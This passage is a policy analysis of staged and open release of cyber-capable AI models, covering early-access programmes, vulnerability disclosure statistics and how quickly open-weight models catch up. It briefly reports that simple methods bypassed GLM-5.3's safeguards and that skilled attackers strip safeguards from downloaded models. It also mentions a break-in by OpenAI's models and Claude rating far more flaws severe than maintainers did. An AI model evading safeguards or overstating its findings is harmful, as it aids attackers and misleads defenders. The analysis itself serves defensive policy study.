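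Commey concludes from this that a developer should end a head start when certain milestones are met, such as tested patches and protected systems, instead of after a number of months chosen in advance. This would make the result easier to check. But it would be difficult to carry out if one important vendor fell far behind, because every extra month would give attackers more time to find a substitute for the model.

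### When open release does more good

Commey compares four policies: controlled access, a defenders-first window that ends in an open-weight release, open weights with safeguards, and open weights with few restrictions. Skilled attackers can remove the safeguards from a downloaded model. In the baseline case, the safeguards still deter 62 per cent of misuse by amateurs, but they also make the model 13 per cent less effective for defenders. Fable 5's filtered public release does not fit neatly into any of the four policies.

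The faster sophisticated attackers find substitutes for a controlled AI model, the less control delays them and the better open release compares. In a simplified version of the mathematical model, there may be a rate of finding substitutes above which open release is better, but there may also be no such rate. If amateurs would do enough damage with an openly released model, control is better however easily experts get around it. Open release is better even when nobody has a substitute if its general benefits are large enough.

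Immediate broad release is therefore the better choice only if several conditions hold together. Broad access must produce repairs that a small group of partners would not have made, for instance because volunteers know obscure software. Defenders must also turn the model into working protection fast enough to compete with attackers. When Commey added delays between receiving an open-weight model and using it effectively, immediate safeguarded release beat the defenders-first window only if defenders put the model to use sooner than sophisticated attackers did. That condition is hard to meet because owners take so long to patch. Finally, the harm from misuse by amateurs, and the lasting harm from being unable to recall the model, must be small enough not to outweigh the benefits.

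The argument for openness is strongest when the attacker of most concern already has an equally good model. In an example with invented numbers, a state already has such a model. Releasing a similar one with open weights would prevent $50 million of harm a year by helping defenders who now lack access, and bring $20 million a year in other benefits. It would also enable $40 million a year of amateur misuse, leaving a net gain of $30 million a year. At Commey's discount rate of 35 per cent, a permanent gain of that size is worth 30/0.35, or about $86 million, today. Open release is then better if the expected one-time cost of an irreversible release is below $86 million. If amateur misuse came to $75 million a year, open release would be worse, even though controlling access would not stop the state.

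With the baseline values, the best policy is a defenders-first window of 1.72 years, with safeguarded open weights close behind. Commey warns against taking that length as advice, since it is close to the model's two-year maximum. It also depends on a delay cost that Commey had to assume.

Commey then tried 2,048 combinations of inputs. Safeguarded open weights were best in 43.6 per cent of them, the defenders-first window in 31.3 per cent, controlled access in 18.3 per cent and minimally restricted weights in 6.8 per cent. These shares depend on the ranges tried, so they are not probabilities. Controlled access, for example, was best in 7.7 per cent of combinations with narrower ranges and in 32.3 per cent with wider ones.

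Whether controlled access was best depended more on the amount of amateur misuse than on how fast attackers found substitutes. It was best in 2.5 per cent of the combinations with the least amateur misuse and 38.2 per cent of those with the most. It was best in 25.3 per cent of combinations in the quarter with the slowest substitution and 12.9 per cent in the quarter with the fastest. The other benefits of wide access, such as privacy and competition, affected the ranking at least as much as the speed of substitution did. Two people who agree about how fast attackers find substitutes could therefore still disagree about release, because they value those benefits differently or expect different amounts of amateur misuse.

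### Whose costs the developer counts

Landolt and Commey's models also suggest two opposite errors that a private developer might make. In *The Oracle's Gambit*, delay costs the developer money, so it may release the model too early for the public's good. Commey points out that restricting access can be profitable, because it protects subscription income and keeps customers dependent. A developer that profits this way and ignores the losses of defenders without access may keep the restrictions in place too long.

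Which pressure is stronger for Anthropic and OpenAI depends on sales figures that outsiders mostly cannot see.

Commey lists six quantities that nobody has yet measured well enough to use the model for a real decision:

- how long sophisticated attackers need to get an adequate substitute
- how long different kinds of defenders need, and at what cost
- how long it takes to get from access to tested protection on real systems
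- how many attackers only a public release would enable, and how much harm they would do
- how much extra defensive work broad access would produce
- how often a provider's safeguards block legitimate defenders, and how long it takes to get an exception

Developers could collect much of this data. They know when each partner got access and how often their filters refuse approved users, and they could ask partners to report when patches reached their customers' machines. How long attackers wait to get a model is harder to measure, because thieves and intelligence agencies do not announce when they have obtained one.

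## What early access did for defenders

Attackers rarely reveal which models they have, but defenders leave a public record when they publish and fix flaws. In November 2026 Mosk, of Queen Mary University of London, used those records to study the first six months of Project Glasswing, which gave selected firms early access to Mythos Preview. He estimates that these firms published more than twice as many flaws as they would have without early access. They repaired reported flaws as quickly as before. Attackers exploited a smaller share of the firms' flaws, but not a measurably smaller number.

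### Comparing firms with and without the model

Mosk studied 13 firms: Glasswing's twelve launch partners and IBM, which joined in May. Their disclosures rose sharply after the launch, but other things changed in those months too, including the quality of public AI models. To separate the effect of access from these changes, he measured how much disclosures rose over the same period at firms without access, and assumed that the partners' disclosures would otherwise have grown at the same rate. Economists call this method difference-in-differences.

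Suppose a partner published 20 flaws a month before the launch and 50 after it, while firms without access went from 10 to 12, a rise of 20 per cent. Without the model, the partner would probably have grown at the same rate and reached 24. The estimated effect is therefore the increase from 24 to 50, or about 108 per cent.

The main comparison group is 267 Chinese firms, which Mosk followed from October 2025 to September 2026. Anthropic has barred Chinese-controlled companies from its models since September 2025, so none of these firms could join Glasswing later. Adding nine Russian firms, which Anthropic also excludes, left the estimate unchanged because they had only ten flaws in total.

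As a check, Mosk compared the partners with 26 large firms from other countries, such as Oracle, Adobe and Intel. The comparison stops at the end of May because Anthropic added about 150 more partners on 2 June without naming them. The data include all 176,384 CVE entries published between January 2024 and October 2026 and 720 flaws that appear only in China's national database.

| Outcome for the 13 partners | Compared with Chinese firms | Compared with 26 other large firms |
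|---|---|---|
| Flaws published | About 120% more | About 40% more |
| Share exploited within a month | Down 0.9 points from 1.4% | No clear change |
| Share exploited within three months | No clear change | Down 1.2 points from 1.9% |
| Share already exploited when published | Down 0.8 points from 1.2% | Down 0.9 points from 1.4% |
| Number exploited within three months | Too few cases to estimate | No clear change |

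The average partner had been publishing 29 flaws a month, so a 120 per cent increase means about 36 more a month. High-impact flaws, which could do more damage than the median flaw, rose by about 150 per cent. Flaws that a stranger can exploit over the internet without an account roughly doubled. So did flaws that no automatic test can confirm, such as the missing check on who may open a file in the hospital's document-sharing software.

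The partners do not seem to have simply published a backlog of old reports. The median time between reserving a CVE identifier and publishing the flaw fell from 75 days to 22, and the number of flaws that had waited more than 90 days did not change. This evidence is not conclusive, because vendors who find a flaw themselves can wait until they have a fix before reserving an identifier.

### How much of the increase came from the model

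Several checks support Mosk's main estimate. The partners and the Chinese firms did not clearly diverge before early access began, and he found no effect when he tested as if the programme had started a year earlier. The estimate stays between 100 and 139 per cent when any one partner is left out.

Individual partners varied widely around the average. Google went from disclosing about 70 flaws a month before the launch to 671 a month between June and September, and Microsoft went from 100 to 592. VulnCheck also reports a 563 per cent increase in disclosures for Google's Chrome browser. The Linux Foundation's monthly total rose only from 9 to 10. JPMorganChase published no flaws, so the results exclude any it found in its own banking systems. Anthropic chose some of the world's largest technology firms as partners, and a small vendor with few security staff might gain much less.

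The Chinese firms are an imperfect comparison. Three router makers account for about half of their flaws. China also has different disclosure rules. Vendors must report flaws to a ministry within two days, and researchers may not publish details before a fix is available. If the government had tightened these rules after April, the comparison would exaggerate Glasswing's effect. Mosk found no sign of this. Chinese firms' disclosures rose from 157 to 193 a month, and independent researchers reported more flaws in the firms' products. But he cannot rule out that the authorities kept some flaws out of every public database.

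A bigger problem is that the Chinese firms could not use the leading public American models either, and on ExploitBench the Chinese model GLM-5.2 scored less than half as much as Mythos Preview. Part of the 120 per cent may therefore reflect access to American AI in general. When Mosk separated out the increase that began in February, the month Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, the estimated effect of access to Mythos Preview fell to about 63 per cent. That may be too low, because many partners were already using Mythos Preview in March.

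The 26 other large firms could use public American models, which makes them a better match. But the 40 per cent estimate covers only April and May. The effect measured against the Chinese firms was also smaller in those two months than from June onwards.

Another reason for caution is that many of the extra flaws were reported by outsiders, most of whom did not have Mythos Preview, although some may have worked for other partners. After the launch, the average partner published 28 more flaws a month found by its own staff, 36 more reported by outsiders and 22 more with no named finder. The outsiders' extra reports probably had more to do with public AI models and growing interest in these firms' products. Mosk treats the internal increase, from 4 a month to 32, as the most direct evidence that the model helped. The model clearly helped the partners find flaws, but the 120 per cent figure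 probably overestimates its effect.

### The Firefox repairs

Mozilla, which is not among Mosk's 13 firms, tried an early version of Mythos Preview on Firefox. According to Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026), Firefox 150, released in April, fixed 271 flaws that the model had found. Mozilla rated 180 of them high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. In all of April, Mozilla fixed 423 security flaws, compared with 20 to 30 a month in 2025. By its rough breakdown, Mythos Preview found nearly three quarters of the 423. More than 100 people contributed code to the fixes, far more than most volunteer projects have.

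An earlier search with Claude Opus 4.6 covered nearly 6,000 files and produced 112 reports, 22 of them security flaws, according to The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos*. The newer model explains only part of the rise from 22 to the 271 found with Mythos Preview. Between the two searches, Mozilla built a system that makes a model test each suspected flaw by running the code, which weeds out false reports. Mozilla credits both this system and better models, and had already found serious flaws by using the system with public models. Defenders can therefore prepare before they get a restricted model, and Mozilla says its preparation let it start quickly when Mythos Preview arrived.

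Mozilla said it had not seen "any bugs that couldn't have been found by an elite human researcher". The model's advantage was speed. Repairing the bugs was more valuable because skilled attackers could have found them too, although nobody knows whether any had.

Mozilla rates a flaw as high severity when the way the program fails suggests that an attacker might be able to exploit it, usually without building an exploit to check. Taking over Firefox generally requires several flaws, because the browser has layers of protection. Mozilla also saw the models repeatedly try and fail to get through a part of the browser that it had redesigned after earlier reports from researchers.

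### Counts of severe flaws

Epoch AI (2026), a research group, counted the high- and critical-severity CVEs published by 21 major software makers and open-source projects. The monthly record was about 490 before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The count reached about 1,550 in June and 2,500 in July. Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026) shows that severe flaws across all organisations that issue CVEs rose from an average of about 1,630 a month in 2025 to 8,492 in October 2026 and 7,995 in November.

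These figures fit Mosk's findings but do not isolate the effect of early access. OpenAI was also giving selected defenders access to its models, and Epoch AI notes that more people may have been looking for flaws. Some of the largest increases came from firms outside the first group of partners. Oracle, for example, published 67 flaws a month in April and May and an average of 719 a month from June to September. Oracle may have received Mythos Preview in the June expansion, but Anthropic did not name the new participants.

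CVE counts can also leave out many of the flaws that defenders find. Mozilla groups flaws found by its own staff, and in Firefox 150 it put 316 of them under three CVE entries. Some browser makers issue no CVEs for such flaws. This weakens VulnCheck's criticism that Glasswing had led to only 442 CVEs credited to Anthropic by November, about 0.5 per cent of the year's total. Partners also need not credit Anthropic for flaws they found in their own software.

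VulnCheck also points out that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 flaws, and questions whether the flaws were dangerous. But the number exploited would also be low if defenders had fixed dangerous flaws before attackers found them.

There is better evidence that the model overrates the flaws it finds. In May Anthropic reported that its partners had found more than 10,000 severe flaws, including 400 at the internet company Cloudflare. It also reported a check of 1,752 open-source flaws that Mythos Preview had rated severe. The reviewers, mostly outside security firms, judged 91 per cent to be real but only 62 per cent to be severe. In September VulnCheck's Garrity compared ratings for flaws that both Claude and the software's maintainers had assessed. Claude rated 91.5 per cent of them severe, and the maintainers 51.3 per cent. Anthropic did not say who had rated the partners' 10,000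 flaws. If nobody had checked the model's ratings, the true number of severe flaws might be nearer 6,000.

Anthropic more recently claimed that 94.2 per cent of its open-source findings are real, but KIberblick points out that this figure covers only the 17 per cent of findings that outside firms had reviewed, and that Anthropic counts duplicates as real. Maintainers who receive unreviewed reports can expect worse results, as curl's maintainer found.

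Bruce Schneier, a longtime writer on computer security, objected in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that almost none of the reported flaws had patches and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without details. Anthropic had a good reason to withhold details of unpatched flaws, but outsiders cannot check its totals without them. Schneier also denied that Mythos Preview is better than other models at finding flaws. In independent tests, Mythos Preview's clearest lead was in exploiting flaws. Mozilla's results suggest that it was also better at finding them, but Mozilla had improved its search system in the meantime.

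### Whether repair kept up

To see whether the extra flaws slowed repairs, Mosk used the Zero Day Initiative's records of when it reported each flaw to a vendor and when the fix came out. The partners did not slow down relative to other vendors, and the estimates rule out a slowdown of more than about 13 per cent. He also found that Linux distributors such as Debian and Red Hat, which pass other developers' fixes on to users, still took a median of one day to do so for flaws in the partners' software.

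These measures leave out flaws that vendors had found but not yet fixed or published. Mosk's main estimate implies about 470 extra disclosures a month across the 13 firms, or fewer than 3,000 in six months. Anthropic's roughly 50 partners, however, found more than 10,000 severe flaws in about a month. The difference is partly because Anthropic's figure covers more organisations, and partly because owners of online services can fix flaws without publishing them. But many of the flaws may still be unfixed.

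A quick patch may also be faulty. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 write patches for six serious flaws under varying conditions. Both models had a low rate of complete repairs. Their patches often blocked only some of the ways to exploit a flaw and sometimes changed how the program behaved. The researchers did not test Mythos Preview, which Anthropic says many Glasswing partners now use to write patches. If engineers miss such mistakes, Mosk's data will count the flaw as repaired even though attackers can still exploit it.

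The data also don't include when users installed the patches. Mosk's results therefore show that the partners removed more flaws from their software, but not how much safer their customers' systems became.

### What changed for attackers

Much of the fall in the share of flaws that attackers exploited came from the 13 partners publishing more flaws, so the fall alone does not show that defenders succeeded. Before the launch, the partners together published about 380 flaws a month, and attackers exploited about 6.5 of these, or 1.7 per cent, within three months. If the partners publish 760 flaws and attackers still exploit 6.5, the share halves even though nobody has prevented an attack. Mosk also concludes that the share fell because the partners published more flaws, and that the number exploited did not measurably change.

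The share of published flaws that were zero-days, here meaning that attackers were already exploiting them when the vendor published them, fell by about 70 per cent relative to Chinese firms and 60 per cent relative to the other large firms. This too could happen without any benefit to victims. Vendors learn of many zero-days because someone notices an attack, but the flaws they find by searching code are usually not under attack. Publishing many more of these flaws lowers the zero-day share even if the number of zero-days stays the same.

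The steady number of exploited flaws is still mildly encouraging, because each disclosure also tells attackers where to look. The extra flaws seemed as dangerous as earlier ones according to a standard system for predicting exploitation, and the number with public exploit code rose by about two thirds. Yet Mosk found no evidence that attackers exploited the extra flaws. He suggests that attackers can handle only so many flaws and choose the most rewarding. Garrity told the podcast Open Source Security (2026) that the number of exploited flaws was not growing year on year, although Google's count for 2026 shows an increase.

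Exploited flaws are so rare that Mosk's data can rule out a doubling in their number but not a moderate change in either direction. The count also covers only flaws published up to May, which he followed for three months. Follow-up ended in August, when ARTEX had only just appeared, so the result is weak evidence about attackers who use such tools. Any benefit to victims may take longer to appear, because most of the zero-days attackers used that summer were probably developed before Glasswing began.

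### Outside researchers

Independent researchers who earn bug bounties did not get Mythos Preview, but those who searched the partners' software now had to compete with staff who had it. Mosk followed 7,237 outside researchers and teams credited with finding at least one flaw in 2024. After the launch, those who had worked only on the partners' software reported 57 per cent fewer flaws in it than researchers who had not worked on it. They also reported about two and a half times as many flaws in other non-Chinese firms' software, and were no more likely to stop reporting altogether.

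If researchers move to software that vendors are not searching with a strong model, some of Glasswing's benefit spreads to firms without access. But the effect is small, at about one fewer flaw in the partners' software every two years per researcher, among the 981 who had done more than half of their 2024 work on that software. Part of the drop may be the continuation of a decline that began in 2025.

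Established researchers may have lost discoveries to newcomers as well as to the partners' own staff. Outsiders as a whole reported three times as many flaws to the partners after the launch, mostly because of people who had received no credits in 2024. Mosk's data do not include bounty payments, so established researchers' income could have fallen even if they reported as many flaws as before.

### Early access compared with public release

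Mosk compares firms that had the model with firms that did not, but a developer deciding between early access and immediate public release needs to compare how the same firms would do under each option. With a public release, the 13 partner firms would also have had Mythos Preview and would probably have found many of the same flaws. Most of the extra disclosures are therefore a benefit of having the model, which the firms could have had without a head start.

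A head start helps only if it prevents attacks that would have happened had defenders and attackers received the model on the same day. Landolt and colleagues estimate that benefit from assumed inputs, but Mosk cannot measure it because Anthropic never released Mythos Preview to everyone. In an experiment, a developer could give a model to similar defenders on randomly chosen dates and compare how many flaws each group fixed. The developer would still have trouble measuring how many attacks were prevented, because a public release reaches attackers everywhere at once and leaves no unaffected group of potential victims for comparison.

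## How soon attackers get an equivalent model elsewhere

A head start can prevent attacks only until attackers get a substitute for the withheld model. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, and a downloadable substitute followed about five to seven months later, depending on how closely it has to match Mythos Preview. Some attackers may have found another kind of substitute sooner.

### Routes to a substitute

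A rival developer may release a similar model. GPT-5.5 came out in the same month as Mythos Preview. A June review by Epoch AI cites sceptics who pointed out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks without causing a catastrophe. But ordinary customers got GPT-5.5 with filters, and with those on, it made no progress on any exploit in ExploitGym. A rival's model helps attackers only if its filters are weak or attackers can get an account with fewer filters.

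A developer may also publish a model's weights (its parameters), which anyone can then run without filters.

Another route is distillation, in which a developer sends a hosted model many requests and trains its own model on the answers. The hosted model's filters may limit what the copy learns. The Decoder suggests this is one reason Kimi K3, a Chinese model released in July, trailed American models by so much in attack tests, which is plausible but unproven. A developer may not need to copy attack skills, however. According to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), the Chinese company Z.ai announced its August model under the title "Frontier Coding with Emergent Cyber Capabilities". The title suggests that the model's attack skills came with better programming, as Anthropic said of Mythos Preview.

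Attackers who steal a model's weights get the whole model, without filters or monitoring, even if other developers are far from building an equivalent. Commey notes that Anthropic's safety policy requires stronger security for the model itself as its capabilities grow.

People who can't open an account in their own name can buy access through an intermediary or use a stolen login. The developer can still see the requests and close the account, so this is less dependable than having a copy of the model.

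An attacker needs only one of these routes to work. In Commey's mathematical model, if three independent routes would each take two years on average, the first succeeds after eight months on average. Closing one of the three extends the average wait to only a year.

Open weights differ from the other routes because every attacker can get them on the same day. Commey's model leaves out such shared events and gives each group a separate waiting time. The lag of open-weight models is also the easiest to measure, since testers can download them too.

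### AISI's estimate of the lag

In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared two open-weight models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, with older closed models. To estimate the lag, AISI found the closed model that performed most like each open one and counted the months between their releases.

The first test had 70 short tasks at four levels of difficulty. The 18 easiest suit someone with a technical background but little security experience, and the eight hardest usually require a decade of experience. Each model had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. At every level of difficulty, GLM-5.2 performed like Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which came out four months earlier. V4-Pro performed like Claude Opus 4.5, which came out five months earlier.

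The second test was The Last Ones, the 32-step simulated company network. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled, which put it level with Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. V4-Pro was more than seven months behind the best models on long attacks, because it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not among the best at attacks even when it was new.

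AISI estimates that open-weight models lag by four to seven months, down from six to ten months for those released between January and September 2025. The two ends of the range come from different tests, one using short tasks and the other using networks, so the range is not a margin of error. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than short tasks. It also can't tell whether a model stalled because it lacked attack skills or lost track of a long plan. The true lag may be slightly shorter, because AISI did not tune its set-up to get the best performance from the open models.

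The method can date only the skill levels that open models have already reached. In July, no open model had matched Mythos Preview, and AISI warned that its result did not predict whether or when one would.

The open models were also cheaper to run:

| | Opus 4.6 | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.5 | V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network attempt of 100 million tokens | $85 | $46 | $85 | $1.19 |
| One short task that both models in the pair always solve | $15.17 | $6.12 | $12.50 | $0.28 |

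The second row is the fairer comparison, because V4-Pro's $1.19 attempt did not get as far as the $85 one. In that row, V4-Pro still cost about one forty-fifth as much as Opus 4.5. AISI calculated these costs from the developers' advertised prices but ran the open models through other providers, so actual costs may differ. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) put GLM-5.2's running cost at roughly half that of its American rivals.

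### Open-weight releases from July to November

Tests by the American government also found GLM-5.2's cyber skills similar to those of Opus 4.6 (CAISI, 2026), which supports AISI's estimate.

Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, came out on 16 July. It scored 32 per cent on ExploitBench, against 24 per cent for GLM-5.2, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The leading American models averaged about 76 per cent, according to The Decoder. The American models managed to run code of their choosing on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws tested, while Kimi K3 did so on none.

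Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps on The Last Ones and finished one attempt in ten. Opus 4.6, released five months earlier, had averaged 16 steps, so the lag on this test was also about five months. Kimi K3's overall cyber rating is less certain than the other models' because it is based only on ExploitBench.

As Woodward and Rogoyski point out, the testers switched off the American models' safeguards. Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. For someone without approved access, who could use the American models only with their safeguards on, Kimi K3 may already have been the better attack tool. Moonshot later published the weights under a custom licence, according to TechInformed.

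Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the company held back the weights for two weeks while approved security partners evaluated the model, then released them under the permissive MIT licence. Two weeks is enough for a few quick repairs, but most owners take much longer to patch their systems.

Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) found in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits on its own. In their simulated tests, simple methods got past its safeguards 64 to 100 per cent of the time but failed against safeguarded Claude models. *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview in exploit tests. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, which developed GLM-5.3, and benefits if customers and governments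 think that unfiltered models are dangerous, but CAISI had also rated GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

Irregular tested whole attacks and found a larger gap. GLM-5.3 completed 3 of Irregular's 13 multi-stage scenarios at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). That was the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model, but it was still behind the leading models. The two findings are compatible because a model can be a good substitute for writing exploits without being a good substitute for breaking into a network unaided.

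Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that, in a test by Epoch AI, GLM-5.3 used patches that had not yet reached users to compromise six versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each. Mythos Preview had built Firefox exploits from unreleased patches earlier in the year, but attackers could not download it.

The closest match so far is Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October, with open weights in November. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published in December, compared the two models on three new simulated networks that had stronger defences but no staff defending them. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) gives the results. On a small company network, Kimi K3.1 Pro finished three attempts in ten and Mythos 5 finished two. On a harder version, Kimi K3.1 Pro finished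 once and Mythos 5 came close. With so few attempts, the differences could easily be due to chance. Neither model completed the hardest network, which two of OpenAI's newer models had completed. Kimi K3.1 Pro refused none of the tasks, and each successful attack cost about $42.

| Open-weight model | Closed models with similar results | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2, short tasks (AISI) | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
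| GLM-5.2, simulated network (AISI) | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| Kimi K3, simulated network (UK AISI and CAISI) | Opus 4.6 | About 5 months |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, simulated networks (AISI) | Mythos 5 | About 4 months to release, 5 to open weights |

Epoch AI's estimate looks longer. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* finds that GLM-5.3 scores where the best closed models stood six to seven months earlier. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) described this in *The Epoch Brief* as the gap between "today's best open-weight model" and the closed models of six to seven months before. Six to seven months before October is about when Mythos Preview appeared. Measured from GLM-5.3's release in August, the lag would be about two months shorter, which is close to AISI's range.

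### Anthropic's forecast

On 2 June, Anthropic forecast that many other companies would have models like Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, or between December 2026 and June 2027. By the end of September, Fasano and colleagues wrote that such models "have now arrived".

The first downloadable models came sooner than Anthropic expected. GLM-5.3's weights became public about three months after the forecast, and Kimi K3.1 Pro's after about five. It is too early to say whether "many" companies will have such models by June. Besides Anthropic's, only OpenAI's and Moonshot's models clearly reach that level in public tests, with Z.ai's close behind on exploits. Anthropic's warning that some of these models might lack safeguards has already come true, because neither Chinese model's safeguards offer much protection.

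OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. If the lag stays at four to seven months, an open-weight model should match it between January and April 2027. Martin cites Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which similarly thinks open-weight models are likely to match today's leading closed models in 2027.

The lag could also grow. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) quotes Pukar Hamal, head of SecurityPal AI, who argues that Chinese developers lack the advanced chips and data they need to keep up. Such shortages may slow them later, but the lag has held steady since the summer despite the large jump in closed models' skill in April.

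### Whether smaller models are enough

Some security companies argue that attackers do not need a model like Mythos Preview, because smaller models find many of the same flaws when good software directs them. One of these companies, AISLE, sells AI-based security and claimed in June that its system of agents already outperformed Mythos in several tests, according to Axios. If they are right, withholding the best model does little to stop attackers from finding flaws.

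Critics reply that recognising a flaw in code someone has already singled out is much easier than finding it in a whole program. Suppose a program has 100,000 functions (separate blocks of code), ten of which contain a serious flaw. A small model recognises 90 per cent of flaws but raises a false alarm on 5 per cent of sound functions. If a tester shows it only the ten flawed functions, it will get nine right and look impressive. If it has to search the whole program, it will find the same nine flaws but also raise about 5,000 false alarms that someone has to check. A model with a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent would raise about 100.

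Searching a whole program is even harder when a flaw lies in how distant parts of the code work together, because no single function looks wrong. Checking possible flaws also takes much of the work. According to noze, people sorted through 759 crashes in the research behind CyberGym, another security benchmark, and confirmed only nine zero-days.

The surrounding software can do some of that checking, which is the best argument for AISLE's position. Mozilla's testing system, for example, helped public models find serious flaws in Firefox. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) argues that testing a model alone understates the risk, because attackers use it with tools and a harness. Cheaper models are improving too, according to *AI’s ‘middle class’ has gotten dramatically better at hacking* (Johnson, 2026).

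AISLE and Booz Allen both sell security services. AISLE benefits if customers believe they don't need another company's restricted model, just as Anthropic benefits if customers believe its model is unique.

The critics' reply is persuasive about attackers who search unfamiliar software for new flaws, but much less so about attackers who study patches. A patch shows attackers the relevant code before all users have installed the fix, which gives them much the same advantage as a model has in an easy test that points it to the flawed code. Smaller models may therefore already be good enough to find recently patched flaws. The attacker still has to write an exploit, and stronger models have had their clearest lead at that task.

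### From a benchmark score to an attack

If an equivalent model comes out five months after a closed one, a gang still has to get it running, connect it to suitable tools and learn to use them before the gang has a working attack tool.

Getting the hardware to run a model can be part of the delay. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up 1.4 terabytes when compressed to half a byte each, a common size. That would fill 18 AI chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters and would fill two such chips, before counting the memory it needs while running. A state or a well-funded gang can buy or rent that equipment, and others can pay a hosting company to run the model.

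ARTEX users' preference for cheap DeepSeek models suggests that many criminals may not want the best model. Sanabria (2026), in *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index*, wrote in September that he had seen no increase in the use of zero-days, probably because years-old flaws still work well enough. On this view, a more capable substitute changes little for opportunistic criminals until owners patch the old flaws.

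Saxe draws a different conclusion from similar facts in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*. He argues that no single task holds most criminal groups back, so an agent they can run privately and use throughout an attack matters more to them than a model that is exceptionally good at writing exploits. By that standard, some groups had what they needed in June, months before an open-weight model matched Mythos 5.

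Other attackers can get a substitute sooner than the benchmarks suggest, for instance by using a stolen login. A hosted model with weak safeguards is also useful to them before its weights are public. Kimi K3.1 Pro was such a model in October, although its developer could still have cut off an attacker's access.

Defenders cannot use the whole lag, because they have to wait for access. Anthropic added roughly 150 organisations to Glasswing in June, eight weeks after the launch. They had less than three months to find and repair flaws before GLM-5.3's weights came out.

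### Why open release is permanent

A developer can switch off a hosted model that proves more dangerous than expected, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, but it has no control over copies people have downloaded. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai acknowledged it would be unable to control how people changed or used GLM-5.3.

A developer has to decide whether to release a model before it knows everything the model can do, because tests before release may miss abilities that appear when people train the model further or build better tools for it. ARTEX made existing models more useful to attackers without changing their weights. An open-weight model that seems safe at release can therefore become more dangerous later.

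The benefits of releasing an open-weight model are also permanent, because no company or government can switch it off. Defenders can run the model on confidential data without sending the data to anyone. When Hugging Face investigated the break-in by OpenAI's models, safeguards on the leading American models blocked its requests for help, so it used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model.

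## Who is left without access, and what governments do

Hugging Face could switch to an open-weight model because it had the staff and hardware to run one. Many defenders have neither, and are not in the early-access programmes. Restricting early access lets approved defenders repair their software sooner, while everyone else waits and may face attackers who have already found a substitute for the restricted model.

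An organisation without early access to a model still benefits if its suppliers have it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a hospital runs 50 programs with one serious flaw each. Vendors with early access make 35 of the programs and fix 80 per cent of their flaws, which leaves 7. Vendors without access make the other 15 and fix 20 per cent, which leaves 12. The hospital is much safer with 19 flaws instead of 50, but 12 of those 19 are in software from vendors without access.

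### Volunteer maintainers

OpenAI's *Daybreak* page cites an estimate that open-source code underpins 70 to 90 per cent of modern software. Small teams with little money maintain much of that code. In April, IAPS pointed out that Anthropic's $100 million in credits was going mainly to large technology firms and to more than 40 other organisations that Anthropic had not fully identified. Outsiders could not tell how much would reach maintainers.

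Many maintainers need time and help more than they need a model. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, called the restricted launch of Mythos Preview an "amazingly successful marketing stunt", according to Gizmodo's *Daybreak, OpenAI's Answer to Anthropic's Project Glasswing, Has Arrived*. His project may have lost little by waiting for access, since researchers have searched curl for flaws for years, but an obscure library that nobody has examined has more to lose.

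OpenAI's Patch the Planet programme offers maintainers checked findings and tested patches. OpenAI counts 65 projects under review, 1,885 findings and 661 patches. Maintainers have accepted 458 patches, which is 69 per cent of the patches and equal to about 24 per cent of the number of findings. Anthropic's comparable figure in early November was 12 per cent. The companies count differently, and OpenAI's 65 projects may be better staffed than average, but the gap is what one would expect if maintainers deal faster with reports that include a working fix. OpenAI has committed $17 million in credits and direct support to this and related open-source work.

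### Small organisations

Water companies, rural hospitals and town councils lack money, urgency and technical expertise, according to *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, a report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. Some also depend on suppliers that may not have received early access. IAPS noted that Glasswing's known members at launch did not include Siemens, Rockwell or Schneider Electric, which make the equipment that controls pumps and power lines. These companies may be among the unnamed organisations that joined in June.

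OpenAI has made the largest offer to this group. On 3 September, its *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) committed $1 billion in subsidised access, training and technical support, starting in the United States. Water and electricity operators, state and local governments, community banks, non-profits and open-source maintainers can apply. OpenAI wants them to use the money within six months, by early March 2027.

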